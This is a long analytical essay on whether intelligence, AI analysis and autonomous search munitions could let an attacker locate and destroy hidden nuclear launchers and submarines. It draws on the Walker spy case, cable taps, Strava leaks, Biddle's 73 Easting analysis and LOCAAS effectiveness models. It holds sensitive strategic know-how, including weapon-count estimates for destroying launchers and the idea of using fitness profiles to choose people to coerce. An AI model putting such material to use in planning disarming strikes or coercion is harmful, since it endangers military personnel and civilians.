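Long and Green credit intercepted communications with part of the navy's success in trailing Soviet submarines, although most details remain secret. Their evidence on mobile missiles is newer and less direct. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its SS-25 road-mobile missile, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to make such missiles targetable. According to an official history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the standard was to destroy at least 50–75% of the force. Destroying that share of Russia's present 198 launchers would leave 50 to 99 intact.

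Long and Green describe two ways to use a launcher's radio messages. The first is to locate the transmitter by comparing how several receivers pick up its signal. Satellites alone could narrow its position only to an area several kilometres across, so Long and Green doubt that this was enough to track launchers. The second is to read the messages. If a unit reports that it has reached "Location XYZ", and analysts have learned over the years which clearing that name refers to, they know the unit's position precisely.

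Suppose a radio fix places a launcher within 5 kilometres, the launcher drives off at 50 kilometres an hour, and a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive. By Li's figures for open country, destroying the launcher would take about 90 warheads. If a decoded message shows that the unit will spend the night at a site already on the attacker's map, one may be enough, so code-breaking and patient record-keeping could replace most of the warheads.

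It is unclear how often the United States managed this. The NSA history has two pages on mobile missiles, and censors blacked out both. Long and Green cite a historian who says the NSA intercepted messages from the SS-24, a missile carried by train, and from the shorter-range SS-20. They also cite a Russian officer who wrote that intercepts had revealed where the SS-24 trains were, but his source was the Western press. They infer that the same techniques would probably have worked against the SS-25, which is carried by truck. But trains are confined to railway lines, so success against them is weaker evidence that the techniques would work against trucks.

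Later technology strengthens Long and Green's argument. For the war in Iraq, the United States built a system that combined intercepts from the ground, aircraft and satellites in real time to locate people making telephone calls. It also has stealthy drones, and ground sensors small enough to disguise as rocks. They note that Li's study of Chinese launchers considered only radar satellites.

Long and Green also think the failed hunt for Iraqi Scuds is a poor guide to finding nuclear forces. Iraqi crews used telephone lines and couriers, so the Americans had little to intercept, and nobody had mapped the crews' hiding places before the war. Long and Green doubt that a nuclear force would operate this way, because its leaders' control over it would be slow and fragile. The alternative, letting local commanders decide when to fire, is dangerous. Still, the Iraqi example shows that a force can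 choose to stay off the radio. A nuclear unit that drove between prepared shelters could connect to a buried cable at each one, which would limit its movement but let it communicate without radio.

The article won a prize from the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. In a mostly admiring review, Ross (2015, *Article Review 41*) calls it smart and carefully documented, but predicts that defenders of the older view will object to how often it relies on words such as "likely", "could have" and "suggestive". That objection is fair for mobile missiles, where the evidence mostly shows that the United States had the means and the motive. Ross worries more that such intelligence, if it works, tempts leaders to strike first in a crisis and pushes rivals into an arms race.

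Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any time, and they stress that mapping a missile force takes years of continuous watching.

### What the Walker ring gave the Soviet Union

In October 1967 John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who was short of money, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to spy. He brought a key list, which gave the settings a cipher machine would use the following month. In January 1968 he supplied a key list for the KW-7, the most widely used American cipher machine. Later that month North Korea captured the spy ship USS *Pueblo* with a KW-7 on board. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the American services knew the machine was compromised but assumed nobody could read their messages without the keys.

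Walker, and later a friend he recruited, kept supplying the keys. Smith (1997), in *Ultra and the Walker Case*, reports that a Soviet defector said the ring let the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, decipher more than a million messages. Smith, a US Navy captain, dates this to 1967 to 1984. American investigators never found the leak themselves, and the FBI arrested Walker in May 1985 because his former wife had reported him.

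For 17 years, the Soviet Union could read much of the US Navy's message traffic, and Walker had run the radio room of a missile submarine. *Assessing harm from spying case* (1985), a newspaper article from the month after his arrest, reported fears that he had provided clues to where these submarines were. Yet in their 1982 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could not find them in the open ocean. The agencies did not know about Walker, so they could have been wrong, but no public evidence has since shown that they were.

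One reason may be delay. The KGB arranged only about two deliveries a year, and Walker said he supplied mostly old key lists because the navy guarded them less closely. Smith thinks many messages were months old by the time the Soviets read them. The other reason is that there are no position reports to decipher if a submarine doesn't send any. The lasting benefit was knowledge of American plans, equipment and habits. Boris Solomatin, the KGB officer who accepted Walker's offer, said it helped the Soviet Union understand how the American military thought.

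Smith compares the case with Britain's reading of German naval messages in the Second World War. The British often deciphered the messages quickly enough to steer convoys away from German submarines. But the German navy directed its submarines by radio and had them report back, which missile submarines on patrol avoid doing.

### Tapping the seabed cables

Beginning in the early 1970s, American submarines placed recording devices on a Soviet naval cable under the Sea of Okhotsk, in an operation called Ivy Bells. They also tapped a cable in the Barents Sea. Long and Green say the recordings contained a great deal about the timing and tactics of Soviet patrols and about maintenance problems. That would have helped the U.S. Navy decide when and where to wait for a missile submarine.

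The recordings could not be used to track nuclear forces from day to day, because a submarine had to return to collect them. Hackaday (2026) reports that later devices could store a year's worth. If a submarine collected them once a year, the average conversation would be six months old before anyone heard it.

The Okhotsk tap lasted almost a decade. In 1981 satellites showed Soviet ships gathered above the cable, and American divers found that the device was gone. *The Mission Behind Operation Ivy Bells and How It Was Discovered* says that Ronald Pelton, an NSA employee, had sold the secret for $35,000. He took no documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Soviet Spy Ronald W. Pelton to be Released from Prison* (2015) explains that he sold what he remembered. His disclosure ended an operation that had taken specially equipped submarines and years of work.

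### Submarine crews on a jogging app

Some information about patrols is now public. In January 2025 the newspaper *Le Monde* reported that sailors at Île Longue, the base of France's four missile submarines, had been recording their runs on Strava, a fitness app. Staff handed in their phones at checkpoints but kept their smartwatches, which uploaded the runs later (Nilsson-Julien, *French submarine crew accidentally leak sensitive information through Strava app*, 2025). More than 450 people used the app at the base over ten years, many under their real names (Mezha, *Secret data on submarines accidentally disclosed through Strava jogging app in France*, 2025).

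The gaps between runs were more revealing than the runs themselves because they suggested when a submarine was on patrol. NDTV's *Fitness App Leads To Massive Security Breach On French Nuclear Submarines* describes three men who all stopped recording on 3 February 2023 and started again on 25 March, presumably because they were on the same submarine. One of them later wrote of spending more than two and a half months on board, longer than the 50-day gap, so patrol dates inferred this way are only approximate. The French navy called the situation problematic but not a major risk.

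The navy was probably right about the submarine's position, because a watch cannot receive satellite navigation signals or upload anything from deep water. Surface ships lack this protection. Gizmodo's *Strava's Fitness App Exposed the Real-Time Location of a French Aircraft Carrier* reports that a sailor's 35-minute run in March 2026 gave away the position of the carrier *Charles de Gaulle* or one of its escorts. The leaks have continued despite the publicity. The European Conservative's *Strava Tracks 18,000 French Military Personnel* says that *Le Monde* identified 18,599 users at around 100 French military sites, including Île Longue.

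Such profiles supply names, routines and home addresses, which a foreign service could use to choose people to bribe or threaten. It could then try to learn from a crew member what the app does not record.

### Which delays AI could shorten

The age of a stolen position when the attacker finally uses it has four parts:

age = time to collect + time to deliver + time to decipher + time to read and understand.

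AI most clearly shortens the time needed to read and connect what has been collected. A person who read one message a minute for eight hours a day, without a day off, would need almost six years to read a million. A language model could translate and sort them in hours, and link a tanker driver in one message to the unit he was on his way to meet in another. A program could also compare thousands of jogging profiles with family photographs and local news to build a calendar of patrols, work that took *Le Monde*'s reporters a long time. But faster reading would not have made up for the half a year the Soviet Union had to wait for Walker's next package.

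Computer intrusion could shorten collection and delivery much more, because an intruder can copy a file and send it home in seconds. This makes AI's ability to find flaws in software and ciphers especially important. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. A signature proves who sent a message but does not hide its contents, and an improved attack is not necessarily practical. Still, the result makes it harder to trust a system merely because human experts have failed to break it.

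### Secrets that can be guessed and secrets that cannot

In October 2026 an internal Claude model solved an old puzzle about elliptic curves, which underlie much of the internet's encryption and many of its digital signatures. In 2000 the United States adopted a set of standard curves built from "seed" numbers that the NSA had supplied without explanation, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available explanation was that an NSA employee had made the seeds from a joke sentence about himself and a colleague deserving a raise. People had pursued that explanation for years before the model found the true origin in under half an hour.

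The seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator whose starting point was the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the method and dated the clock times to 1997–98. A seed is 160 bits long, so about 10⁴⁸ are possible. But two years contain only about 63 million seconds, and a computer testing a million starting times a second could try them all in about a minute.

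Computing power had not been the obstacle, since an ordinary computer could have run that search decades earlier. People had been searching among the wrong possibilities, partly because they trusted a witness's memory. This is good evidence for the view that intelligence is decisive: a secret that looks random may have a simple origin, and a better guess about its origin can make it easy to recover. A military key that somebody had generated in the same careless way would be just as exposed. (The curves themselves are no weaker for the discovery, which makes a deliberate weakness less plausible.)

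Sound encryption prevents an attacker from locating forces by reading intercepted messages. If a 128-bit key is truly random and the cipher has no flaw, an attacker has about 3 × 10³⁸ keys to try. At a trillion keys a second, trying them all would take about 10¹⁹ years, roughly a billion times the age of the universe. A more intelligent attacker could do better only by finding a flaw in the cipher or stealing the key.

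A one-time pad has no flaw for codebreakers to find. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never uses that key again. Every possible message of that length then fits the intercepted text equally well, so codebreakers cannot tell which one the sender wrote. The British used one-time pads to pass on what they had learned from German messages. The pads are impractical for heavy traffic, but broadcasts to submarines are slow. At 300 bits a second, 80 days of broadcasting needs a key of about 260 megabytes, which fits on a small memory card. Somebody still has to make the card, deliver it and keep it safe, and a spy like Walker could copy it.

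Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons are not networked, which rules out the simplest kind of intrusion, but people can carry software into an isolated system. Long and Green mention that human agents helped to get Stuxnet, a destructive computer virus, into Iran's nuclear programme. However, an attacker who wants to learn a position, rather than sabotage a machine, must also get information out in time, and a submarine at depth has almost no way to send any.

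Intrusion might instead stop the defender from using weapons that the attacker cannot find. Long and Green cite a report that in the 1980s the United States discovered a weakness that would have let it block the Soviet high command's orders to missile forces, submarines and aircraft. The Soviet Union apparently fixed the weakness. A government that fears such an attack can also tell its crews in advance what to do if orders stop arriving.

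### Old positions and planted ones

A stolen position goes out of date as quickly as a sonar contact. If a submarine can move at 10 kilometres an hour, the area it could be in grows to about 180,000 square kilometres after a day and 8.9 million after a week, close to the original search area of 10 million. Habits and procedures change far more slowly, which is why Walker's material was valuable even when it was months old. But a navy that suspects a leak can change its patrol areas within days, and the attacker may not find out until the missiles are in flight.

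Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most technically feasible, because most launchers would be in their garrisons and only a handful of submarines would be in unknown positions. Intercepted messages would help less in such an attack, since they are most useful against launchers that have left their garrisons. Spies would also struggle to locate the remaining targets, the submarines, whose positions are the least likely to be on record ashore. An attacker that waited for a crisis would have more radio traffic to intercept, but would also face many more moving targets and a more suspicious opponent.

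The attacker also has to consider whether the defender planted the plan. The KGB suspected a trap when Walker appeared, and Solomatin trusted him only after comparing his key list with NSA papers from another spy. Suppose analysts are 95% sure that a stolen patrol plan is genuine. They then apply a test that every genuine plan would pass, but so would one in five planted plans. If the plan passes, their confidence rises to about 99%, which leaves about a 1% chance that the plan was planted and the whole fleet is somewhere else.

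An attacker could check further by sending an aircraft to see whether one or two submarines are where the stolen plan puts them. That takes far less hardware than searching an ocean, so the plan would still replace most of the sensors. But the aircraft might alert the defender, and a careful deceiver would make sure the first few positions were true.

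## Skill in using forces against quantity of forces in past wars

An attacker that knows roughly where some hidden launchers are still has to destroy them with the ships, aircraft and missiles it owns. A better planner might destroy more launchers with the same forces. No state has tried to disarm a nuclear power, so the evidence on how much difference skill can make comes from conventional wars.

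### Numbers, technology and skill

According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), the American political scientist Stephen Biddle sorted theories of victory into those that credit numbers, those that credit better technology, and those that credit skill in using forces. Scholars call the combination of numbers, wealth and technology material preponderance.

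The historian Phillips Payson O'Brien argues that great-power wars go to whoever can better sustain industry, finance, shipping and supply, according to *How Modern Wars Are Really Won* (2026), a summary of his book *War and Power*. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and relative military capability as predictors of who wins wars between states, and found capability the most consistent. Ludvík looked at nine of the great powers' wars over about 160 years and found that the side with the higher military spending won six, while the side with the larger peacetime army won only four. Nine coin tosses produce six or more heads about a quarter of the time, so such a small sample can't show much either way.

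A simple model explains why numbers ought to matter. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester assumed that every soldier can see and shoot at every enemy. Under that assumption,

fighting strength = quality of each soldier × (number of soldiers)².

An army outnumbered three to one then needs soldiers who are nine times as effective. But under the same formula, a clever commander can make up for smaller numbers by fighting the enemy one group at a time. If 100 tanks meet 140 equally good ones all at once, the 100 lose. If they catch the 140 in two separate groups of 70, they beat the first group with about 71 tanks left (the square root of 100² − 70²) and the second with about 14 left.

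### Biddle's modern system

Biddle's theory begins with Lanchester's assumption that everybody can see everybody. His *Military Power* (2004) argues that the central fact about battle since about 1900 is that weapons have become so deadly that large groups of troops who move in the open die. By 1918 the armies on the Western Front had converged on methods for avoiding this, which Biddle calls the modern system.

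Soldiers use cover, which stops bullets, and concealment, which stops the enemy from seeing them. They disperse, so that one shell kills few of them. While some move, others fire to keep the enemy's heads down (suppression). Small groups choose their own routes under junior leaders, and infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft work together so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses (combined arms). On a larger scale, defenders deploy in depth and hold back reserves, while attackers thin out their forces along most of the front to concentrate them on one part of it.

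These methods reduce the extra losses that better enemy weapons cause. A gun that reaches twice as far kills many more soldiers standing in a field, but few more of those in a well-hidden trench. As weapons improve, armies that expose themselves should therefore lose more heavily, while results between two skilled armies should change little. Biddle judges success by casualties, ground taken and time. He thinks technology matters, mostly because it raises the penalty for handling forces badly.

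Many armies never master the system. It takes long training and junior leaders who act on their own initiative, and a government that fears its own officers may not want either.

### Two battles and three collections of data

The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book, points out that Biddle picked battles whose outcomes the material theories should have predicted well. In Operation Michael, in March 1918, the Germans attacked the British on the Somme with few tanks and only slightly more men, at a time when defence was supposed to be stronger than attack, but they broke through a shallow British defence. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British attacked in Normandy with far more tanks, aircraft and men than the Germans had. Their tanks advanced on a narrow front, exposed and poorly supported, and failed against a deep, concealed defence with strong reserves.

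Biddle chose these two battles as hard cases for his theory, which makes them more persuasive than two favourable ones would be. But he knew the results when he judged how skilfully each side had fought, and it is easy to find mistakes in a defeat. Skill also had limits in Operation Michael, where the Germans broke through but could not turn the breakthrough into a decisive victory.

Biddle's statistics cover many more cases but test his theory less directly. None of the three datasets he used on wars, battles and weapons records how armies fought, so he had to use stand-ins, such as an army's nationality, and test indirect implications of the theory, such as whether results became more varied as weapons improved. Most of the predictions he drew from theories based on numbers and technology failed, while most of his own theory's predictions held up at least partly. This is useful support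 for his theory, but its strength depends on how well the stand-ins reflect the way armies fought.

### The battle of 73 Easting

The most striking evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) tries to explain why a coalition of 795,000 troops lost only 240 while destroying a large Iraqi army. Every published forecast of coalition losses had been too high, the closest by a factor of three.

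On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, an American cavalry regiment ran into a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard near a map line called 73 Easting. The leading troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter vehicles, hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In the whole battle the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles, and their fire destroyed one American vehicle. The Americans had thermal sights, which detect heat through blowing sand, but Biddle doubts that equipment explains the result. US Marines with 1960s tanks also lost very few vehicles in the war. At the US Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, a highly practised home team simulating older Soviet tanks almost always beats visiting units with the latest American tanks.

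The Iraqis made two mistakes whose effects Biddle could test. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, which made the tanks visible from miles away and didn't protect them. Their forward posts also failed to warn the main force, so many crews were out of their vehicles when the shooting began. Researchers had rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation called Janus, and Biddle compared runs that changed one thing at a time. The American force in the battle had 68 armoured vehicles.

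| American equipment | American advance | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | Skilled | Both | 2 |
| As in 1991 | Skilled | No warning | 5 |
| As in 1991 | Skilled | Poor positions | About 2 |
| As in 1991 | Skilled | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Skilled | Both | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Skilled | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Skilled | Both | 40 |
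| As in 1991 | Strung out | Both | More than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis made neither mistake, they lost about 30 vehicles instead of 86. The attacker's thermal sights no longer mattered much, because a tank below ground level stays hidden until its crew sees a target, and by then the attacker is too close for seeing further to help.

The table is good evidence that skill and technology multiply each other's effects rather than simply adding together, but weaker evidence for the exact numbers. Zirkle (1992), a report on the Janus reconstruction, describes the adjustments needed to make the simulation match the real battle. The other rows can't be checked against a real battle, and the strength of the effect depends on how the program represents a tank hidden in sand.

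### Is skill a product of wealth?

Researchers have also tried to explain why some armies are more skilled than others. Biddle and Long (2004), in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, concluded that democracies seem to fight well because of better-educated people, good relations between soldiers and governments, and Western culture. In 2010, the political scientist Michael Beckley reran their analysis on the same 381 battles, adding only income per head. He measured success as the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's.

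Richer sides fought better per soldier, and once Beckley controlled for income, schooling and Western culture generally no longer made a clear difference. Democracy was associated with worse results. Countries that had recently had coups also fought worse, whether or not he controlled for income. Military spending per soldier made little difference once he included the other factors, so a poor country could not build a good army just by spending more on it.

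Beckley also objects to part of Biddle's case against numbers. Casualty ratios measure how well each soldier fights, and there is no reason to expect a bigger army to have better soldiers. A country can also win by accepting terrible losses. The materially weaker side wins about half of all wars, but this is not surprising, because a state that is weaker in both resources and resolve usually gives way without fighting.

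The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Beckley thinks development gives an army both better equipment and more skilled people, and income per head can't separate the two. Biddle's simulation separates them but doesn't explain where the skill came from. If both are right, countries build up skill slowly and at great expense, much as they do ships.

Testing Biddle's theory more directly requires judging how the armies in many battles actually fought, which Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz attempted in *What Determines Military Victory? Testing the Modern System* (2012). Such things are hard to measure. *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* criticises Grauer and Horowitz, as well as Biddle and Long, for using recent coups to measure relations between soldiers and governments. A country may have no coups because its officers are loyal, or because its ruler has purged and divided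 them so thoroughly that they can't organise one. This measure would give both armies the same score even though they would fight very differently.

### Drones over Ukraine

Biddle accepts that one development would overturn his theory, a system that could reliably find and destroy targets whatever the terrain or cover. The war in Ukraine has come closer to this than any earlier war. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* reports the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon's view that drones have "revolutionized the close fight" and nearly ended unobserved movement along a front of about 600 miles.

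Analysts disagree about whether skill or mass is behind this. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, emphasises mass, using Lanchester's laws and other models to explain how large numbers of cheap, accurate drones undermine the old rule of concentrating one's forces. Kasapoglu, in *Ukraine's Drone War*, writes that manoeuvre increasingly depends on first wearing down the enemy's sensors, weapons, supplies and command networks. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* comes closer to the skill explanation, arguing that the advantage increasingly goes to whoever adapts fastest and links sensors, decisions and weapons most quickly.

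According to an article from the Hoover Institution, drones have made exposed soldiers and vehicles easier to hit but have been less useful for taking and holding ground. This fits Biddle's theory better than it fits the talk of revolution. Writers at War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, also urge caution and say they are revising some of their earlier views. They cite historians who think medieval cavalry dominated because the institutions that had produced disciplined infantry had collapsed, not because horsemen were inherently superior. Drones might similarly look decisive against armies that have not yet adapted to them.

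Russia and Ukraine exposed each other's forces with better software and tactics, but also with huge numbers of drones launched from close by. If those drones watch a strip 20 kilometres deep along the whole front, they cover about 19,000 square kilometres. China is about 500 times as large, and an attacker hunting its nuclear launchers would have no front line near them to fly drones from. The war in Ukraine therefore gives some reason to think that concealment can fail on land, but not that it would fail without a great deal of hardware.

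### What carries over to hunting nuclear forces

Parts of this record do suggest that a superior planner would have an advantage. In the simulation of 73 Easting, taking away the Americans' thermal sights raised their losses from 2 vehicles to 16, but letting their formation straggle raised them to more than 25, so good handling mattered more than one of the best sensors on the battlefield. If an attacker's submarines, aircraft and satellites currently work together badly, better coordination could help as much as buying many more of them.

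The simulation also suggests that being fairly careful may not protect the hiding side. Iraqi forces that corrected only one of their two mistakes did about as badly as those that corrected neither. Biddle concludes that the more advanced the attacker is, the fewer mistakes a defender can safely make. His argument is about weapons, but it extends naturally to a far more intelligent attacker, which would notice mistakes that human analysts miss. Nuclear forces do make mistakes, as when French sailors uploaded their runs.

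But the same theory explains why hidden launchers survive. Dispersion and concealment are the core of the modern system, and a submarine alone in the ocean or a truck alone in a forest relies on little else. Its crew also has an easier job than infantry, because an army must eventually leave cover to take or hold ground, while a missile crew only has to stay hidden and be able to fire. In 1991, Iraq's Republican Guard could not dig in its tanks properly, but Iraq's Scud crews hid so well that nobody could confirm a single launcher destroyed from the air. Even tanks in the desert were hard to destroy from a distance. Biddle reports that six weeks of almost unopposed bombing destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks in the area, and less than 24% of the Republican Guard's. Ground troops had to find most of the rest.

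Commanders in these wars could also defeat an enemy force one part at a time. The 100 tanks in the Lanchester example win because they fight the two groups of 70 one after the other. This is one of the main ways that skill makes up for numbers, but it is hardly available against a nuclear-armed state, which may fire its remaining launchers after losing the first few. The attacker also can't rely on the typical crew making a mistake. Even if each of China's 132 intercontinental launchers had a 99% chance of giving itself away, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would do so is only about 27%. The attacker's odds are much better if one bad procedure exposes the whole force, as poor doctrine exposed a whole Iraqi brigade.

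The skill that won at 73 Easting came more from years of training than from a plan. The regiment kept its formation through a long march in a sandstorm, and its gunners hit with 85% of their shots. A brilliant plan would not have given a badly trained regiment that skill. Training each unit may matter less in future, because a program that learns to handle one underwater drone well can run on a thousand. It would still need the drones, and realistic practice against an opponent that hides as well as the real one.

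*Military Power* covers land warfare but not war at sea or weapons of mass destruction, so it applies to nuclear forces only by analogy. The analogy supports the claim that greater skill can replace a lot of hardware against an opponent that makes mistakes, especially mistakes shared across its whole force. It gives little reason to expect that skill alone would defeat a force that hides competently, and a disarming strike has to destroy the competent crews too.

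## Weapons that search for their own targets

Wide-area search munitions are the clearest case of software replacing sensors on satellites and aircraft. A conventional bomb has to land within metres of a mobile launcher, so the attacker needs the launcher's exact, current position. A wide-area search munition needs only a rough position, because it flies over an area, finds a target with its own sensor and attacks it. *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search* (Gillen, 2001), a US Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, explains that this shifts part of the search from satellites and aircraft to many small weapons that look at the ground from close range. If the weapons' recognition software were good enough, a satellite sighting half an hour old might be all the attacker needed.

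### The LOCAAS programme

The US Air Force came close to fielding such a weapon, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), which Lockheed Martin built. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* describes a winged weapon about 76 centimetres long that weighed up to 45 kilograms. A small jet engine kept it flying for about 30 minutes while a laser radar measured the shapes of objects below. Its software identified the target, then selected where to hit it and whether the warhead should form a rod, a slug or a spray of fragments. The Air Force wanted to pay $33,000 each, at 1998 prices, if it bought 12,000. It planned to fit 16 on an F-16 fighter and 192 on a B-2 bomber.

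Warwick reports in *Flight International* that an unpowered version of LOCAAS picked out a Scud launcher from an array of tanks. This was a fairly easy test, because an aircraft released the weapon only 1.8 kilometres away and a launcher looks much more like a lorry than like a tank. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a powered version flew more than 74 kilometres in 15 minutes in a 2005 test, then searched for targets and reported what it found. An operator could call off the attack, according to Energy Daily. LOCAAS had by then made five successful flights, one with a live warhead. That is too few to measure how often it would attack the wrong thing over a large area, and FAS's *LOCAAS Evolution Continued* lists advanced recognition algorithms as a requirement for limiting false alarms.

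In *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (CSBA, 2011), Barry Watts explains why the LOCAAS programme ended. The technology appears to have worked by 2005, but senior airmen were uneasy about autonomous robots on the battlefield, and the Air Force dropped it. The Army kept the technology for a time in its own missile system, which it cancelled in April 2010. Watts also blames a failure to understand how useful it would be to attack targets whose location is only roughly known. If he is right, inadequate software or hardware was not why the Air Force gave up LOCAAS.

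### What loitering weapons have shown

A loitering weapon circles over an area until a target appears. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) includes the Harpy class among weapons that can select and attack targets without a human under defined conditions. Harpy homes on radar transmissions, which are comparatively easy to recognise because few other things transmit like an air-defence radar. Such a weapon cannot home on a launcher with its radio switched off, so Harpy's record is little evidence of how well autonomous weapons could hunt launchers. There is hardly any reliable public evidence of how often an autonomous weapon can tell a silent missile truck from other trucks in wartime.

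Some older weapons were designed for a simpler version of this task. CNAS (2021), a report from an American think tank, describes a US Army missile designed to release six submunitions up to 190 miles away, each of which would find its own armoured vehicle. The Army never fielded that version, but the United States did field and use a similar air-dropped weapon. In both cases a person first chose a concentrated group of targets, so the submunitions had little searching to do.

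According to an article in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets requirements for developers but does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

### How much ground one weapon covers

At 360 kilometres an hour, a weapon whose sensor scans a strip 0.6 kilometres wide covers, in half an hour of searching,

360 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 108 square kilometres.

A launcher that drives off at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 2,000 square kilometres after half an hour, and searching that whole area once takes 19 weapons.

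LOCAAS would have performed about as well. Defense Update's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System* gives its speed as 200 knots (370 kilometres an hour), and FAS gives its search area as the equivalent of 113 square kilometres. A separate FAS summary of the programme's goals gives only 50 square kilometres per weapon, with the aircraft staying more than 100 kilometres away. Fuel probably explains the difference, since a weapon with a range of 180 kilometres that flies 100 to reach the area has 80 left, enough to search 48 square kilometres. The attacker would then need 42 weapons for each launcher instead of 19.

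Nineteen weapons are enough only if the launcher has parked. If it keeps driving while they search, the area it could be in grows to almost 8,000 square kilometres by the time the weapons run out of fuel.

### The cost of a false target

A search munition destroys itself when it attacks, so every false alarm it acts on uses up a weapon. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, builds a model around this. The false-attack rate α is the number of lookalikes per square kilometre times the chance that the software mistakes one for a target. If lookalikes are scattered at random, the chance that a weapon searches an area A without a false attack is

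e^(−αA).

At a rate of one false attack per 500 square kilometres searched, a weapon that covers 108 square kilometres has about a 19% chance of being wasted on a false target.

The weapon might reach the launcher before it meets a convincing lookalike. If the launcher is equally likely to be anywhere along the weapon's path, the chance of getting that far is

(1 − e^(−αA)) / (αA),

which is 90% here. Jacques multiplies this by the chance that the software recognises the launcher and the chance that the warhead destroys it. If those are 90% and 80%, the 19 weapons have about a 65% chance of destroying the launcher. One such pass against each of China's 132 intercontinental launchers would use about 2,500 weapons and leave about 46 launchers.

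At one false attack per 50 square kilometres, each weapon has an 88% chance of being wasted on a false target, and the 19 weapons' chance of success drops to about 30%. Jacques says earlier analyses found that the false-attack rate matters most to whether these weapons succeed. Gillen found something similar for a single fleeing launcher, where the number of weapons needed depended much more on false attacks than on the chance of recognising the launcher.

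The rate of false attacks depends on the place as well as the software. Jacques expects far fewer when weapons look for a Scud launcher in the desert than when they look for a command van near a motorway junction. A launcher among the lorries of eastern China would be closer to the case of the van.

A stricter detection threshold wastes fewer weapons but misses more launchers. *Establishment of a system operating characteristic for autonomous wide area search munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter) and *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007) study how to strike this balance when real targets are mixed with false ones. It makes sense to relax the threshold during the flight, because a weapon that hits a lorry by mistake loses a lot of search time if it has 29 minutes of fuel left but almost none if it has one minute left. A government concerned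 about killing lorry drivers might still object.

### What better recognition, cooperation and cueing save

The table shows the average number of weapons an attacker uses for each launcher destroyed. In the starting case above, 19 weapons have a 65% chance of destroying a launcher, which averages about 29 weapons per launcher destroyed. The row for pairs assumes that the software misidentifies one lookalike in five as a launcher and that the two weapons err independently.

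| | One false attack per 500 km² | One false attack per 50 km² |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 29 | 64 |
| Perfect recognition | 24 | 24 |
| Weapons fly in pairs and confirm each target | 50 | 60 |
| Last sighting 15 minutes old instead of 30 | 8 | 17 |

Perfect recognition reduces the number of weapons needed by almost two-thirds where lookalikes are common, but by only about a sixth where they are rare. The number still needed, 24, depends on the size of the area, the warhead, and how much ground each weapon can scan. Software might also increase the ground each weapon can scan. A laser radar sends out a fixed number of pulses a second, so if a program could recognise a launcher from half as many points, the weapon could scan a strip twice as wide, provided the laser reached that far. That would cut the number needed from 24 to about 12.

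A more recent sighting saves the most weapons, whether it comes from faster analysis or more satellites. Knowing where launchers can drive also reduces the number needed. At the average density in Li's survey of Chinese roads, 2,000 square kilometres contain about 340 kilometres of road, and two weapons can fly a combined 360 kilometres. Allowing for turns and doubling back, perhaps three or four could check every road. But the roads also carry lorries that a weapon could mistake for launchers, and the crew may have hidden the launcher under trees.

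Requiring weapons to agree before attacking helps mainly when false attacks are frequent. Jacques compared two weapons that attacked independently with two that had to agree, with both weapons following the same path in each case. At one false attack per 20 square kilometres, requiring agreement raised the chance of success from 20% to 49%. At one per 200 square kilometres, it lowered the chance slightly, from 72% to 70%, because the pair rejected more real targets. Dunkel (2002), in *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, simulated larger groups and found that joint confirmation began to help at roughly the latter rate.

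Dunkel also tried letting the weapons share out attacks without checking each other's identifications. They generally killed fewer targets than weapons with no cooperation, because several would go after a target that one had already found. Gillen found that joint attacks helped mainly when warheads were weak and could not make up for a high false-attack rate. He notes that an earlier RAND study was more favourable to swarms, but its simulated battlefield contained nothing a weapon could mistake for a target.

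Two weapons running the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. In one of Jacques's examples, a weapon has a 10% chance of attacking a randomly chosen lookalike. If another weapon has already mistaken that object for a target, the chance rises to 14.5%. Approaching from different directions makes the errors less alike. In the simulation with many false targets, sending two weapons along the same strip from opposite ends raised their chance of success from 20% to 26%, without extra equipment or communication.

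Much better AI could probably improve on these rules, which date from the early 2000s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL's New Goal* describes Golden Horde, a later Air Force effort to make weapons that plan attacks. But even with the best possible plan, a sensor still has to pass over the ground where the launcher is.

### Getting there before the launcher fires

By Li's figures, blanketing the same area would take up to 119 nuclear warheads. Using nineteen small conventional weapons instead would kill far fewer civilians and leave the attacker's nuclear warheads available to use against silos.

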